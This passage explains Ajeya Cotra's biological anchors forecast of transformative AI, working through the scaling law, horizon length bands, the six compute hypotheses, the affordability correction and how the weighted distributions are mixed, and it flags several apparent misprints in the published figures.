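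Changing the data law without reconsidering the model size is one-sided, however. Cotra chose the model size partly by comparing the AI systems of 2020 with animals, and the language models among them had trained on too little data for their size. A smaller network trained on more data might match the same animal. Suppose a transformative model could be a quarter of the size, as Chinchilla was compared with Gopher. It would perform a quarter of the FLOP per subjective second and need a quarter of the data, so its training would take a sixteenth of the compute. This would more than cancel the ninefold increase, but not the 400-fold one. The factor of four is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the trade-off between model size and data for networks as large as the brain.

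### Data and parameters in current training

Recent work still finds that training compute is best used at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and Gopher used far less data, at one to two tokens per parameter. *EfficientLLM* (2025) notes that the exact ratio may vary, and *Chinchilla Scaling* cites work in which better data lowers the ratio.

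Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model costs less to run, so a developer who expects heavy use can save money overall by training a small model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes this as optimising for the cost of inference, which means running the trained model.

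These higher ratios shouldn't replace 20 in the data formula if P stays at 3e14. At 200 tokens per parameter, for example, D would be 6e16, but a developer would choose that ratio to save on running costs, whereas the 2020 training requirement concerns the cheapest training run that would produce a transformative model. The practice does show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to ability, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they have learned.

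### Extending the law to brain-sized models

The largest model in Kaplan's experiments had 1.5e9 parameters, so applying the results to a model with 3e14 parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 200,000, or 5.3 orders of magnitude. The Chinchilla experiments went up to 1.6e10 parameters, which reduces the extrapolation to 4.3 orders of magnitude. The amount of data must also be extrapolated by about 4 orders of magnitude, from 5e11 tokens to 6e15.

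Such a long extrapolation may still be informative, for several reasons. The models in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments already covered about six OOM in size, and they saw no sign that the trends were breaking down at the upper end. Chinchilla itself was a modest but successful extrapolation, to a model four times larger than any in the experiments behind it. An α of 1 also agrees with learning theory, which didn't depend on those experiments. Beyond text, *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that compute requirements in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, also follow a power law in model size, with a similar exponent.

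But the effect of a small error in the exponent grows with the distance of the extrapolation. If a and b in the Chinchilla formula were 0.35 and 0.32 instead of equal, α would be 1.09, and extrapolating from 70 billion to 3e14 parameters would give more than twice the data requirement that α = 1 gives. The error could also be larger. Between 2020 and 2022, the best estimate of α for a fixed compute budget rose from 0.37 to 1, although both estimates came from careful experiments on the same kind of network. Over the distance from Kaplan's largest model to 3e14 parameters, that difference changes the data requirement by 3.3 OOM.

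K is even harder to extrapolate because it depends on the task, and no one can measure it for a transformative task before someone has trained a model on that task. According to the post on reinforcement learning, this multiplier varies a lot between environments. Estimating the law from reinforcement learning runs instead of language models can change the result by about one order of magnitude, according to Shah's summary.

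The Chinchilla rule gives the mix of parameters and data that achieves the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, but the biological anchors model requires an estimate of how much data it takes to train a transformative network. The rule doesn't give the loss at which a network becomes transformative. A network with 3e14 parameters might become transformative with far less data than the rule recommends, or might fail to even with the full amount.

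The brain doesn't seem to follow these laws. By Cotra's figures, a person takes about 1e9 seconds to grow from infancy to peak productivity. If each data point lasted one subjective second, 6.5e14 data points would last 650,000 times as long. The comparison isn't exact, because evolution did some of the brain's learning in advance. But a network that learned more like a person could need far less data than any law fitted to current networks would predict.

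The extrapolation matters much less for Cotra's hypothesis in which the number of parameters is based on the human genome. That model would have about 7.5e8 parameters, which makes it no larger than the networks in the experiments. Cotra notes that uncertainty about α therefore adds less uncertainty to the estimate of how much data it needs.

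## Horizon length and the total training compute

The scaling law gives the number of data points needed for training, but a data point can be a single word or several years of experience. The effective horizon length, H, is the length of each data point. Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty, since she finds every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

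### What the horizon length measures

Training makes many small changes to a model's parameters and requires evidence about which ones help. The horizon length, H, is the average amount of data the model must process before one can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change improved or worsened its performance. Cotra measures H in subjective seconds.

Predicting the next word has a very short horizon. Each prediction can be checked immediately against the actual next word, so every token is a data point, and a person reads a token in a fraction of a second. Epoch AI gives the slightly longer example of judging whether a sentence is true or false. The model has to read the whole sentence before it can answer, so H might be the time it takes to read the sentence, which is several seconds.

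Learning a new skill over months has a long horizon. Suppose two versions of a model differ slightly in how fast they learn a profession. After a day of practice both are still beginners, so a developer might have to let each practise for three months to see the difference. H would be about 8 million subjective seconds, and all that experience would count as one data point.

H can differ from the length of the task. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra expects its H to be much shorter. Much of what the model has to learn is how to write sensible English, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Other tasks have an H longer than one attempt. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay on forecasting methods, quotes Cotra's list of reasons: feedback may be rare, noisy or biased, results may depend on chance, and some situations may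 be very unusual but very important. If luck largely decides whether a project succeeds, one project gives little evidence about which version of a model is better.

H is also different from the "time horizon" measured by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a trained system can complete at a chosen success rate, whereas H describes the problem the system trained on. A model can train almost entirely on data points of less than a second and still complete tasks that take a person an hour.

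### The full formula and its units

The total training compute is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

| Factor | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| F | Computation the model performs as it runs | FLOP per subjective second |
| H | Length of a data point | Subjective seconds per data point |
| K × P^α | Amount of training data | Data points |

The subjective seconds cancel, as do the data points, leaving FLOP.

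H is defined as an amount of data, Cotra states it in subjective seconds, and the formula uses subjective seconds per data point. These units are consistent because a subjective second corresponds to a fixed amount of data, the amount a person processes in one second. "Per data point" only specifies that H is the length of each data point.

F × H can be thought of as the FLOP needed to process one data point. GPT-3 has 1.75e11 parameters and performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 3.5e11 FLOP per token. At five tokens per subjective second, F is 1.75e12 and H is 0.2 subjective seconds, so F × H is again 3.5e11. At three tokens per subjective second, F would be lower and H longer, but the product would be the same. Multiplying it by GPT-3's 3e11 training tokens gives about 1e23 FLOP.

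That is about a third of the full training compute, because the formula has no separate term for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, count the backward pass as twice the FLOP of the forward pass. Including it would triple the total, adding about half an OOM. The formula also leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world in which a model practises, which Cotra expects to be much less than the compute needed to run the model.

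### Arguments for long and short horizons

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how much more experience neural networks need than people do to learn a task. Professional StarCraft and Dota 2 players train for a few years, while AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota 2 system on 7,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar work about as efficiently as a person. Otherwise, it couldn't take over a wide range of jobs or carry out difficult research without much human help.

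The standard training procedure had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubts that researchers could design one that lets models learn as fast as people do. She expects them to use meta-learning instead, which means training a model to develop its own, better way of learning. Animals probably acquired this ability through natural selection, which could favour a slightly better learner only if it left more offspring. Testing each small improvement therefore took about a generation, or several months to years for the relevant ancestors. Cotra uses this generation time as a naive starting point for the horizon length, H.

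A developer may be able to run a much shorter test than evolution could. Among Cotra's reasons for expecting shorter horizons are:

- People can reward an action immediately if they know that it usually turns out well in the long run.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine many of them into a long plan.
- Skills may carry over from short problems to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic on small numbers could apply them to much larger ones.
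- Some valuable work comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist, for example, may need only hours or days to assess a company.
- The long-term part of a task may be simple and need few examples. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent combat made up for mediocre strategy.

Cotra thinks developers would need time to build the tools for this, so such methods are more likely to reduce H to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She says a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable in later years. Her model keeps these probabilities fixed, so it can account for such improvement only through its general allowance for better algorithms.

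Language models have since provided some evidence for short horizons. AI Futures Project guesses that perhaps 90% of their training is next-token prediction and that most of the rest is simple coding problems and short essays. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, succeeded 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and METR found that the length of task AI systems could manage was doubling about every seven months. METR suggests that developers may have sped up this progress by training models to carry out many steps in a row, so it may be only partly due to skills carrying over from short data points.

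### The three horizon bands

Cotra divides the possible values of H into three bands and treats each as a separate hypothesis. Together they account for 65% of the probability in her final forecast. H is log-uniform within each band, so each band's median is halfway between its ends on a logarithmic scale.

| Band | Range in subjective seconds | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1e3 (about 17 minutes) | 32 seconds |
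| Medium | 1e3 to 1e6 (about 1.7 weeks) | 8.8 hours |
| Long | 1e6 to 1e9 (about 32 years) | 1 year |

The lowest value is close to the shortest horizons in current training, and the highest is longer than early humans took to grow up and have children. Cotra calls the boundaries between the bands somewhat arbitrary.

Part 3 of the report misprints the lower end of the long band as about 8.8 hours, which is the median of the medium band. The lower end should be 1e6 seconds, because Cotra says that each band spans 3 orders of magnitude and that the long band's median is about a year. A log-uniform distribution from 8.8 hours to 1e9 seconds would span 4.5 orders of magnitude and have a median of about 65 days. Epoch AI also uses 1e6 seconds.

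### Multiplying the medians

The totals can be calculated by hand from F = 1e16, P = 3e14, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. The scaling law gives 6.5e14 data points, so training takes 6.5e30 FLOP per subjective second of horizon length. The table compares the results with three sets of published figures. The last column uses Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb of 1e30 FLOP per subjective second of horizon length.

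| Band | By hand | Cotra | Epoch AI | 1e30 × H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2e32 | 1e31 | 1e32 | 3e31 |
| Medium | 2e35 | 3e34 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| Long | 2e38 | 1e38 | 1e37 | 3e37 |

The hand-calculated values are 20 times Cotra's for the short band, 7 times for the medium band and twice for the long band. Rounding probably explains why these ratios differ. The bands differ only in H, and their median horizons are 3 OOM apart, so their median totals should be too. Cotra's are about 3.5 OOM apart and Epoch AI's about 2.5. If the true medians are near 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37, rounding could produce both sets. On a logarithmic scale, 3e31 and 3e37 are each about halfway between powers of 10, so either could reasonably be rounded up or down.

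The hand-calculated values are 6.5 times as high as 1e30 × H in every band. Cotra doesn't explain this difference. A K near 300, which fits GPT-3 and PaLM, would remove it, but there's no direct evidence that she used one. Shah's explanation, that she multiplied whole distributions instead of medians, probably accounts for little of the gap, because the two methods give similar medians when the distributions are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Adding the backward pass would widen the gap. For a quick calculation, 1e30 × H therefore approximates Cotra's distributions better than her own worked value of K does.

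### Why errors in F matter so much

An error in F affects the total twice, because Cotra assumes that P is about F/30. Substituting this into the formula gives:

Training FLOP = H × K × F × (F / 30)^α

The total is therefore proportional to F^(1 + α). When α is 0.8, this is F^1.8, so each OOM increase in F adds 1.8 OOM to the total. A 46-fold increase in F adds 3 OOM, as much as moving from one horizon band to the next.

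The link also widens the distribution of the total. If F has a standard deviation of two OOM, it contributes a standard deviation of 3.6 OOM to the total. If someone rebuilding the calculation mistakenly drew F and P independently, a high F would often be paired with a low P, and the standard deviation would be only about 2.6 OOM. The median would barely change, but very low and very high requirements would look much less likely than they should.

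### The video game example

In her video game example, Cotra applies the formula to a much smaller model to ask why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. GPT-3 could learn from a few examples in its prompt, but mostly on tasks that a person could do in under a minute. One possible explanation is that learning a new game as fast as a person takes a larger model, a longer horizon or both, and that nobody had paid for such a training run.

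The model has 3e9 parameters and an F of 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, so the ratio of F to parameters is again about 30. It trains on 6.5e10 data points of one hour each, or more than seven million years of play. This training takes about 2e25 FLOP and costs about $200 million.

Total training compute grows quickly with F. Going from this model to a transformative one raises F by five OOM, from 1e11 to 1e16. If the horizon stays at one hour, the total rises by 5 × 1.8 = 9 OOM, to about 2e34 FLOP.

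### Training on a mixture of horizons

Most training involves skills with different horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. The overall H is the average length across all data points. Since the lengths can differ by a factor of a billion, a tiny share of very long data points can dominate the average.

Cotra describes three views of the mixture. On one, next-token prediction and similar training teach the model almost everything it needs, so H stays short. On another, perhaps 1% or 10% of the data must be long tasks. If 1% of data points last a year, H is at least 3.7 days, however short the others are.

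On the remaining view, the number of data points falls steadily as the horizon gets longer, because skills learned at one horizon partly carry over to the next. Cotra provides a spreadsheet for this case. It assigns a fraction q of the data to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to the next, and so on. Her published results match a version with ten horizons, from 1 second to 1e9 seconds, in which the longest horizon gets all the remaining data.

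For q = 0.2, the calculation is:

- The nine shorter horizons take 20% of the remaining data each time, which leaves 0.8^9, or 13%, for the longest.
- That 13% contributes 0.13 × 1e9, or about 1.34e8 seconds, to the average.
- The shorter horizons together contribute only about 4e6 seconds.
- The average is about 1.38e8 seconds, or 4.4 years.

For q = 0.8, only about one data point in two million has the longest horizon. Those points contribute 512 seconds to H and the others contribute 409, so H is 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes. The table adds two values of q to Cotra's.

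| q | Share of data at the longest horizon | Overall H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 0.00005% | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.0000001% | 9 seconds |

Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces H, and therefore training compute, by a factor of about 150,000. H is so sensitive to q because each horizon is ten times longer than the one before. The longer horizons contribute more to the average than the shorter ones unless the number of data points falls at least tenfold at each step, which requires a q of 0.9 or more.

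Nobody has a good way to measure q for a transformative model. Cotra was initially most sympathetic to the view that long tasks would dominate, but became very uncertain. She found that different intuitions about this question were an important reason the people she spoke to disagreed about when TAI would arrive.

### Testing whether data grows in proportion to the horizon

The formula assumes that doubling the horizon length H doubles the experience needed. Hilton and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested a simple version of this idea with reinforcement learning. At each step, their network received a random handwritten digit as input and a reward of 1 if it labelled the digit correctly. Its answers did not affect later digits or rewards.

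The researchers then made learning harder by crediting each answer for later rewards as well as its own. They varied h, the number of steps of reward credited to each answer, from 1 to 256. With an h of 1, each answer received credit only for its own reward. With a larger h, the rewards for later answers added noise, and the network needed more examples to average it out.

Hilton and colleagues predicted that the number of examples needed would follow a straight line:

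Examples = A + B × h

In the formula A + B × h, A is the number of examples needed for the task itself, and B × h is the additional number needed because of the longer horizon. In experiments with networks of different sizes, the number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this line closely, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks.

Multiplying by the horizon can therefore overstate the number of examples needed. Suppose A is 99 million examples and B is 1 million. A horizon of 1 takes 100 million examples, and a horizon of 1,000 takes 1,099 million, which is about 11 times as many, not 1,000 times. At very long horizons, A hardly matters and the number of examples grows almost in proportion to the horizon. Hilton and colleagues say it's unclear whether A ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

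This doesn't contradict the formula, because Cotra defines effective horizon length, H, so that data needs grow in proportion to it. The h in the experiment is only the number of steps over which the training procedure takes rewards into account. But the result shows that a task's duration may be a poor estimate of H, and Cotra's case for a long horizon relies on such a duration, the length of a generation.

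Other features of real tasks could make H longer than the experiment suggests. The network received a reward at every step, but a long project might give useful feedback only at the end. A model may also have to try many approaches before it finds one that works, which the digit task never required. In the same paper, Hilton and colleagues found that making the best use of compute required about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1, for a network of a given size. They suggest that differences in horizon length could explain much of this, but they didn't isolate the cause.

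Developers can also reduce the compute needed by training on easier or shorter tasks first. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, concludes that using the length of the final task would overestimate that compute. The researcher suggests estimating each phase of training separately, with its own horizon, but had not yet tested this. The approach would suit language models, which first learn to predict single tokens and then learn from human ratings of whole answers. For a transformative model, however, the phases and their lengths are unknown. The researcher doubts that anyone can improve much on Cotra's broad range of horizons, but leans towards the shorter ones because developers have often found ways to turn long problems into short ones.

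## Combining six hypotheses into one distribution

Multiplying medians gives one number for each hypothesis, but the forecast needs the probability of every possible requirement. Cotra's Python notebook estimates these probabilities by sampling. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, multiplies the values and stores the product. After many repetitions, the share of products in a given range is the estimated probability that the requirement lies in that range.

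The notebook produces one such distribution for each of the six hypotheses. Three are neural network hypotheses, with short, medium and long horizons. The other three are based on the human genome, a human lifetime and all of animal evolution.

### Drawing the samples

For a neural network hypothesis, one draw has five steps:

1. Draw F, the model's FLOP per subjective second, from the distribution with its median at 1e16.
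2. Divide F by about 30 to get P, the number of parameters.
3. Draw K and α, and calculate the number of data points, K × P^α.
4. Draw the horizon length H from the band's log-uniform distribution.
5. Multiply F, H and the number of data points.

The table shows three invented draws for the short band. K stays at 300 and α at 0.8 to keep the arithmetic simple, but the full calculation varies both.

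| F | P | Data points | H (seconds) | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 3e13 | 1.9e13 | 100 | 2e30 |
| 1e16 | 3e14 | 1.2e14 | 5 | 6e30 |
| 1e18 | 3e16 | 4.8e15 | 20 | 1e35 |

The median of the three totals is 6e30 FLOP, but their ordinary average is about 3e34 because the largest is more than 10,000 times either of the others. With realistic inputs, F alone contributes a standard deviation of about 3.6 OOM, and a bell curve that wide on a logarithmic scale has an ordinary average about 15 OOM above its median. Anyone rebuilding the calculation should therefore take the logarithm of each sample before plotting it, and report medians and percentiles.

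Random error from sampling is small. With 100,000 draws, an estimated probability of 10% is typically within 0.1 percentage points of the value that unlimited draws would give. The choice of inputs matters much more. According to *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ought worked with Cotra to build its forecasting platform, Elicit, into the model so that users could see other people's forecasts for various inputs.

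### The genome hypothesis

The genome hypothesis uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes, which are compact instructions for growing large brains, rather than directly through all possible brains. Researchers might be able to do something similar.

Cotra sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome. Each base pair in DNA is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so four base pairs fill one byte and the whole genome fills about 7.5e8 bytes. The inputs are:

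- F keeps its median of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.
- P has a median of 7.5e8, with about three OOM of uncertainty on either side.
- H is log-uniform between 1 and 32 subjective years, or 3e7 to 1e9 seconds. Its median is 1.7e8 seconds, or 5.5 years.
- K and α are the same as for the neural network hypotheses.

Training under the genome hypothesis would resemble evolution, so its horizon is comparable to a generation. Epoch AI explains that this is why the hypothesis has no short-horizon or medium-horizon versions.

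Cotra's median is about 3e33 FLOP. A hand calculation with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 gives 2.1e10 data points and a total of 3.7e34 FLOP, 12 times her median. A K of about 140 would reproduce her figure. Using K = 1,700 also gave results that were too high for the neural network hypotheses, which is further evidence that the published distributions use a lower value.

The genome-sized model has 400,000 times fewer parameters than the model in the long-horizon hypothesis, so it needs about 30,000 times less data. Its median horizon is 5.5 times longer, which offsets part of that reduction, but training still takes several thousand times less compute.

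The genome distribution is also narrower than the neural network ones. The size of the genome is well known, so the only uncertainty in P is how much larger or smaller than the genome the model would have to be. The neural network distributions include a similar uncertainty about the model's size relative to the brain, plus Cotra's uncertainty about the brain's FLOP/s. In the genome hypothesis, P also doesn't depend on F, so a tenfold rise in F multiplies the total by 10 instead of 63.

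Cotra gives the hypothesis two readings. On the literal reading, researchers could design a transformative model with only 7.5e8 parameters within two to five years of trying. She is quite sceptical of this reading. Such a model would perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, whereas ordinary networks perform 1 to 100. If so few parameters were enough to get impressive results, researchers would probably have built such models already to save on training. Nobody knows whether current training methods could find good values for the parameters, even with the right architecture.

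On the looser reading, the model is an ordinary large network, and the genome only indicates how many of its data points must be very long. The rest could be short. Cotra finds this more plausible, but she thinks either version should have produced better results by 2020. Her test case is again a model that learns video games as fast as a person. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so the calculation is 1e11 FLOP per subjective second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5e8 data points, or 2.7e23 FLOP. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, this costs $2.7 million. (Cotra gives $2.25 million.) Several companies could easily have paid that, but no such model existed in 2020, despite various attempts.

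### The lifetime hypothesis

The lifetime and evolution hypotheses each start from a total number of FLOP that biology has already performed, so they don't depend on model size and don't use F, P, H or the scaling law.

For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra counts the computation in one brain between birth and peak productivity, which she puts at about 32 years:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

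That is only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. She then raises the median by three OOM, to 1e27, and calls the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. She has four reasons for making it larger than the single OOM she added to the brain's FLOP/s:

- The AI systems of 2020 already trained on far more experience than a person gets, from about 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 to 10,000 for AlphaStar.
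- In the neural network hypotheses, the single OOM added to F already raises the training compute by about two OOM.
- Running a brain is like operating a machine, while raising one is like manufacturing it. Human technology tends to be one to three OOM worse than nature in the energy it takes to run, but three to five OOM worse in the energy it takes to make.
- Babies may be born with a sense of faces, language or physical objects. A model would have to learn these things, or researchers would need trial and error to build them in.

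In the notebook, Cotra multiplies a distribution for the brain's FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds (one lifetime) and then by a random factor with a median of 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, this factor follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the right. There is thus about a 50% chance that 1,000 lifetimes of brain computation would be enough, and the other 50% is spread over much larger amounts.

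The result is hard to reconcile with the scaling law. By the rule of thumb of 1e30 FLOP per subjective second of horizon, a brain-sized model would need 1,000 times the lifetime median even if each data point lasted only a second. Cotra sees two ways training could take less compute, but considers both unlikely. First, a much smaller model might be enough, with an F of perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 and a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds. At the top of those ranges, with as many parameters as FLOP per subjective second and a K of 1,700, training would take about 7e25 FLOP. Second, researchers might find a way to train a large model on far less data than the trend suggests.

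She also objects to the lifetime hypothesis on economic grounds. If it were right, a company in 2020 could quite possibly have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and world economic growth could then have jumped directly from about 3% to about 30% a year. Companies with that much money had every reason to try, yet AI was still adding comparatively little to the economy.

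### The evolution hypothesis

For the evolution hypothesis, the starting point is all the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra estimates it as follows:

1. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. (The exact conversion is 1.9e16.)
2. The average ancestor was probably tiny. She uses a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system performs about 1e4 FLOP/s.
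3. About 1e21 such animals were alive at any time, so together they performed 1e25 FLOP/s.
4. Over the whole period, this comes to 1e16 × 1e25 = 1e41 FLOP.

The estimate uses worms to represent all animals, but including large brains would barely change the total. Today's seven billion people together perform about 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms, and for most of evolution there were no people.

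Each of these inputs is a distribution in the notebook. Cotra multiplies the result by a factor with a median of 1, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail to the left. The median stays at 1e41, and the left tail accounts for the possibility that researchers need much less computation than evolution did.

The median could arguably be lower too, because researchers could use smaller populations than nature does and give clearer tests of ability. Cotra leaves it at 1e41 partly for simplicity. She may also have undercounted, for instance by ignoring whatever came before true neurons. Lowering the median by several OOM would also put the evolution hypothesis below the long-horizon one. That would be strange, because the evolution hypothesis assumes that researchers' methods are hardly better than natural selection. A commenter on *Roodman's thoughts on biological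 anchors*, a forum post about a review of the draft, points out that 1e41 is therefore more of a soft upper bound than her real estimate of what repeating evolution would take.

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* points out that a simulation of evolution would need an environment for the animals, while Cotra's total covers only their brains. A commenter there thinks the worms' surroundings matter little and suggests allowing one graphics card for each human-sized creature. Ten billion cards at 5e14 FLOP/s each would perform 5e24 FLOP/s, adding about half to Cotra's 1e25 FLOP/s. On those assumptions the omission hardly matters, though a detailed environment for 1e21 worms could require far more computation.

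In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked the estimate against the energy available. They took the total energy the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it to FLOP at the rate at which the human brain or body turns energy into computation. This gave upper bounds of 6e40 and 2e40 FLOP. They regard even these as generous, since most organisms probably compute less efficiently than people. Cotra's figure is two to five times higher than the bounds, which is a small difference for an estimate this uncertain. The bounds don't cap the training requirement, because researchers' methods could be less efficient than evolution.

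### Correcting for compute that was already affordable

Some of the six distributions give a noticeable probability to amounts of compute that companies could already buy in 2020. If 1e23 FLOP were enough, AlphaStar's training run could have produced a transformative model for about $1 million. Cotra therefore reduces the probability of low requirements in every distribution:

- Below 1e23 FLOP, she sets it to zero.
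- Above 1e27 FLOP, she leaves it alone. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a run of this size would have cost $10 billion, so the fact that nobody had done one is little evidence about whether it would work.
- Between the two, the share she keeps rises in a straight line on the logarithmic scale. It is 25% at 1e24, 50% at 1e25 and 75% at 1e26.

The remaining probabilities add up to less than 100%, so she renormalises them by dividing each one by their total. The table shows this calculation for an invented distribution with a median of 1e27.

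| Training FLOP | Before | Average share kept | Remaining | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e23 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1e23 to 1e25 | 14% | 25% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 1e25 to 1e27 | 22% | 75% | 16.5% | 24% |
| Above 1e27 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 71% |
| Total | 100% | | 70% | 100% |

The correction removes 30% of the probability in this distribution, and dividing the rest by 0.7 restores the total to 1. The range above 1e27 gains probability because the alternatives became less likely, although there was no direct evidence for it.

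Cotra's lifetime distribution also loses about 30% of its probability. The short-horizon distribution loses about 10%, and each of the others loses less than 5%. The correction raises the lifetime distribution's median from 1e27 to 1e28, and the report gives both figures.

After renormalising, each distribution adds up to 100% again, so it no longer shows how much probability was removed. That loss should still lower the hypothesis's weight, because the hypothesis gave that much chance to something that didn't happen. Suppose two hypotheses start with a weight of 50% each. If the correction removes 30% of the probability from one and none from the other, their weights become 35 and 50 out of 85, or 41% and 59%.

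Cotra makes this adjustment by judgement when she chooses the weights. She describes it as almost a factor of two against the lifetime hypothesis, but a 30% loss multiplies the weight by 0.7, and halving it would take a 50% loss. Her published weights already include the adjustment, so multiplying the lifetime hypothesis's weight by 0.7 again would count the same evidence twice.

The cutoff at 1e23 FLOP applies only to 2020 algorithms. As algorithms improve, the requirement for a later year can fall below 1e23, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the cutoff again.

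### The chance that all six are too low

Cotra estimates about a 10% chance that training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take more compute than even the evolution hypothesis suggests. She thinks someone could defend 25%, but doesn't see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

Her main argument is that machine learning had already achieved a good deal with far less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar's whole training run used about as much computation as evolution performed in a hundredth of a second, at 1e25 FLOP/s. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. She also argues that 1e41 FLOP is so far beyond any real training run that most experts have never considered what it could do. It could train a model more than eight orders of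 magnitude larger than those of 2020, on much more data than the scaling law requires. An expert could be very pessimistic about machine learning at ordinary scales and still expect such a run to succeed.

The comparison with AlphaStar shows that training can produce skill at a particular task with much less computation than evolution used. It is weaker evidence about the ability to learn new skills quickly. Cotra's case for long horizons is about that ability, which the models of 2020 had not clearly shown.

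The remaining 10% covers the possibility that the requirement is above the evolution hypothesis. When Cotra calculates dates, she assumes that this would mean no transformative AI this century, so the six weights must add up to 90%. If a program rescales them to 100%, a year that should show a 45% probability will show 50%. Cotra draws an arbitrary distribution for the 10% on her chart to stop the software from rescaling the other six, and its position doesn't affect the forecast.

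### Choosing the weights

Cotra gets several of the weights by subtraction. She starts from the long-horizon hypothesis, which she treats as a cautious default. It assumes an ordinary network about ten times larger than the brain, data needs that follow existing trends, and no shortcuts for long tasks. She gives an 80% chance that this hypothesis or one that needs less compute would work, though she can see how someone might put it at a third.

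She then assigns 5% to the lifetime hypothesis, 20% to the short-horizon one, 10% to the genome one and 30% to the medium-horizon one. The medium-horizon hypothesis gets the most because she thinks shortcuts could plausibly cut a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, while reaching the short-horizon range would take five or six. These four weights add up to 65%, so the long-horizon hypothesis gets the remaining 15% of the first 80%, and the evolution hypothesis gets the next 10%.

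| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| None is enough | | 10% | 100% |

Part 3 of Cotra's report gives the short horizon a weight of 20% and the long horizon 15%, but Epoch AI reverses the two. Cotra also says that the three hypotheses that require the least compute have a combined weight of about 35%, which would be 30% with Epoch AI's numbers. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter matches Cotra's figures. The mistake is easy to miss because the three neural network weights add up to 65% either way. It moves five percentage points from the short horizon to the long one, so it can lower the probability for a given budget by up to five points.

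### Mixing the distributions

To combine the hypotheses by sampling, one first picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draws a requirement from its corrected distribution. The same result follows from a weighted sum. For any compute budget:

Probability that the budget is enough = sum of (weight × share of that hypothesis's samples at or below the budget)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a budget covers 90% of the lifetime samples, 60% of the short-horizon ones, 45% of the genome ones, 35% of the medium-horizon ones, 15% of the long-horizon ones and 5% of the evolution ones. Multiplying each share by its hypothesis's weight gives 4.5, 12, 4.5, 10.5, 2.25 and 0.5 percentage points, and the case in which none is enough adds nothing. The total is about a 34% chance that the budget is enough.

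Mixing distributions is different from averaging their medians. Take two equally likely hypotheses, one log-uniform from 1e26 to 1e30 FLOP and the other from 1e36 to 1e40. Their medians are 1e28 and 1e38, and averaging the exponents gives 1e33, which is impossible under both hypotheses and so has no probability in the mixture. The mixture's cumulative probability rises to 50% at 1e30, stays flat until 1e36, and then rises to 100% at 1e40. A budget of 1e30 FLOP therefore has an even chance of being enough, and increasing it by up to six orders of magnitude would not improve that chance.

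In the mixture of Cotra's six hypotheses, a training run of 1e32 FLOP has a substantial chance of being enough, because the lifetime and short-horizon medians lie below 1e32 and those two hypotheses together hold 25% of the weight. That chance would drop to zero if the mixture were replaced by the weighted average of the median exponents, which corresponds to a requirement of about 4e34 FLOP, close to the medium-horizon median. Averaging the medians in FLOP instead of their exponents would be worse, since the evolution hypothesis would dominate and bring the result to about 1e40.

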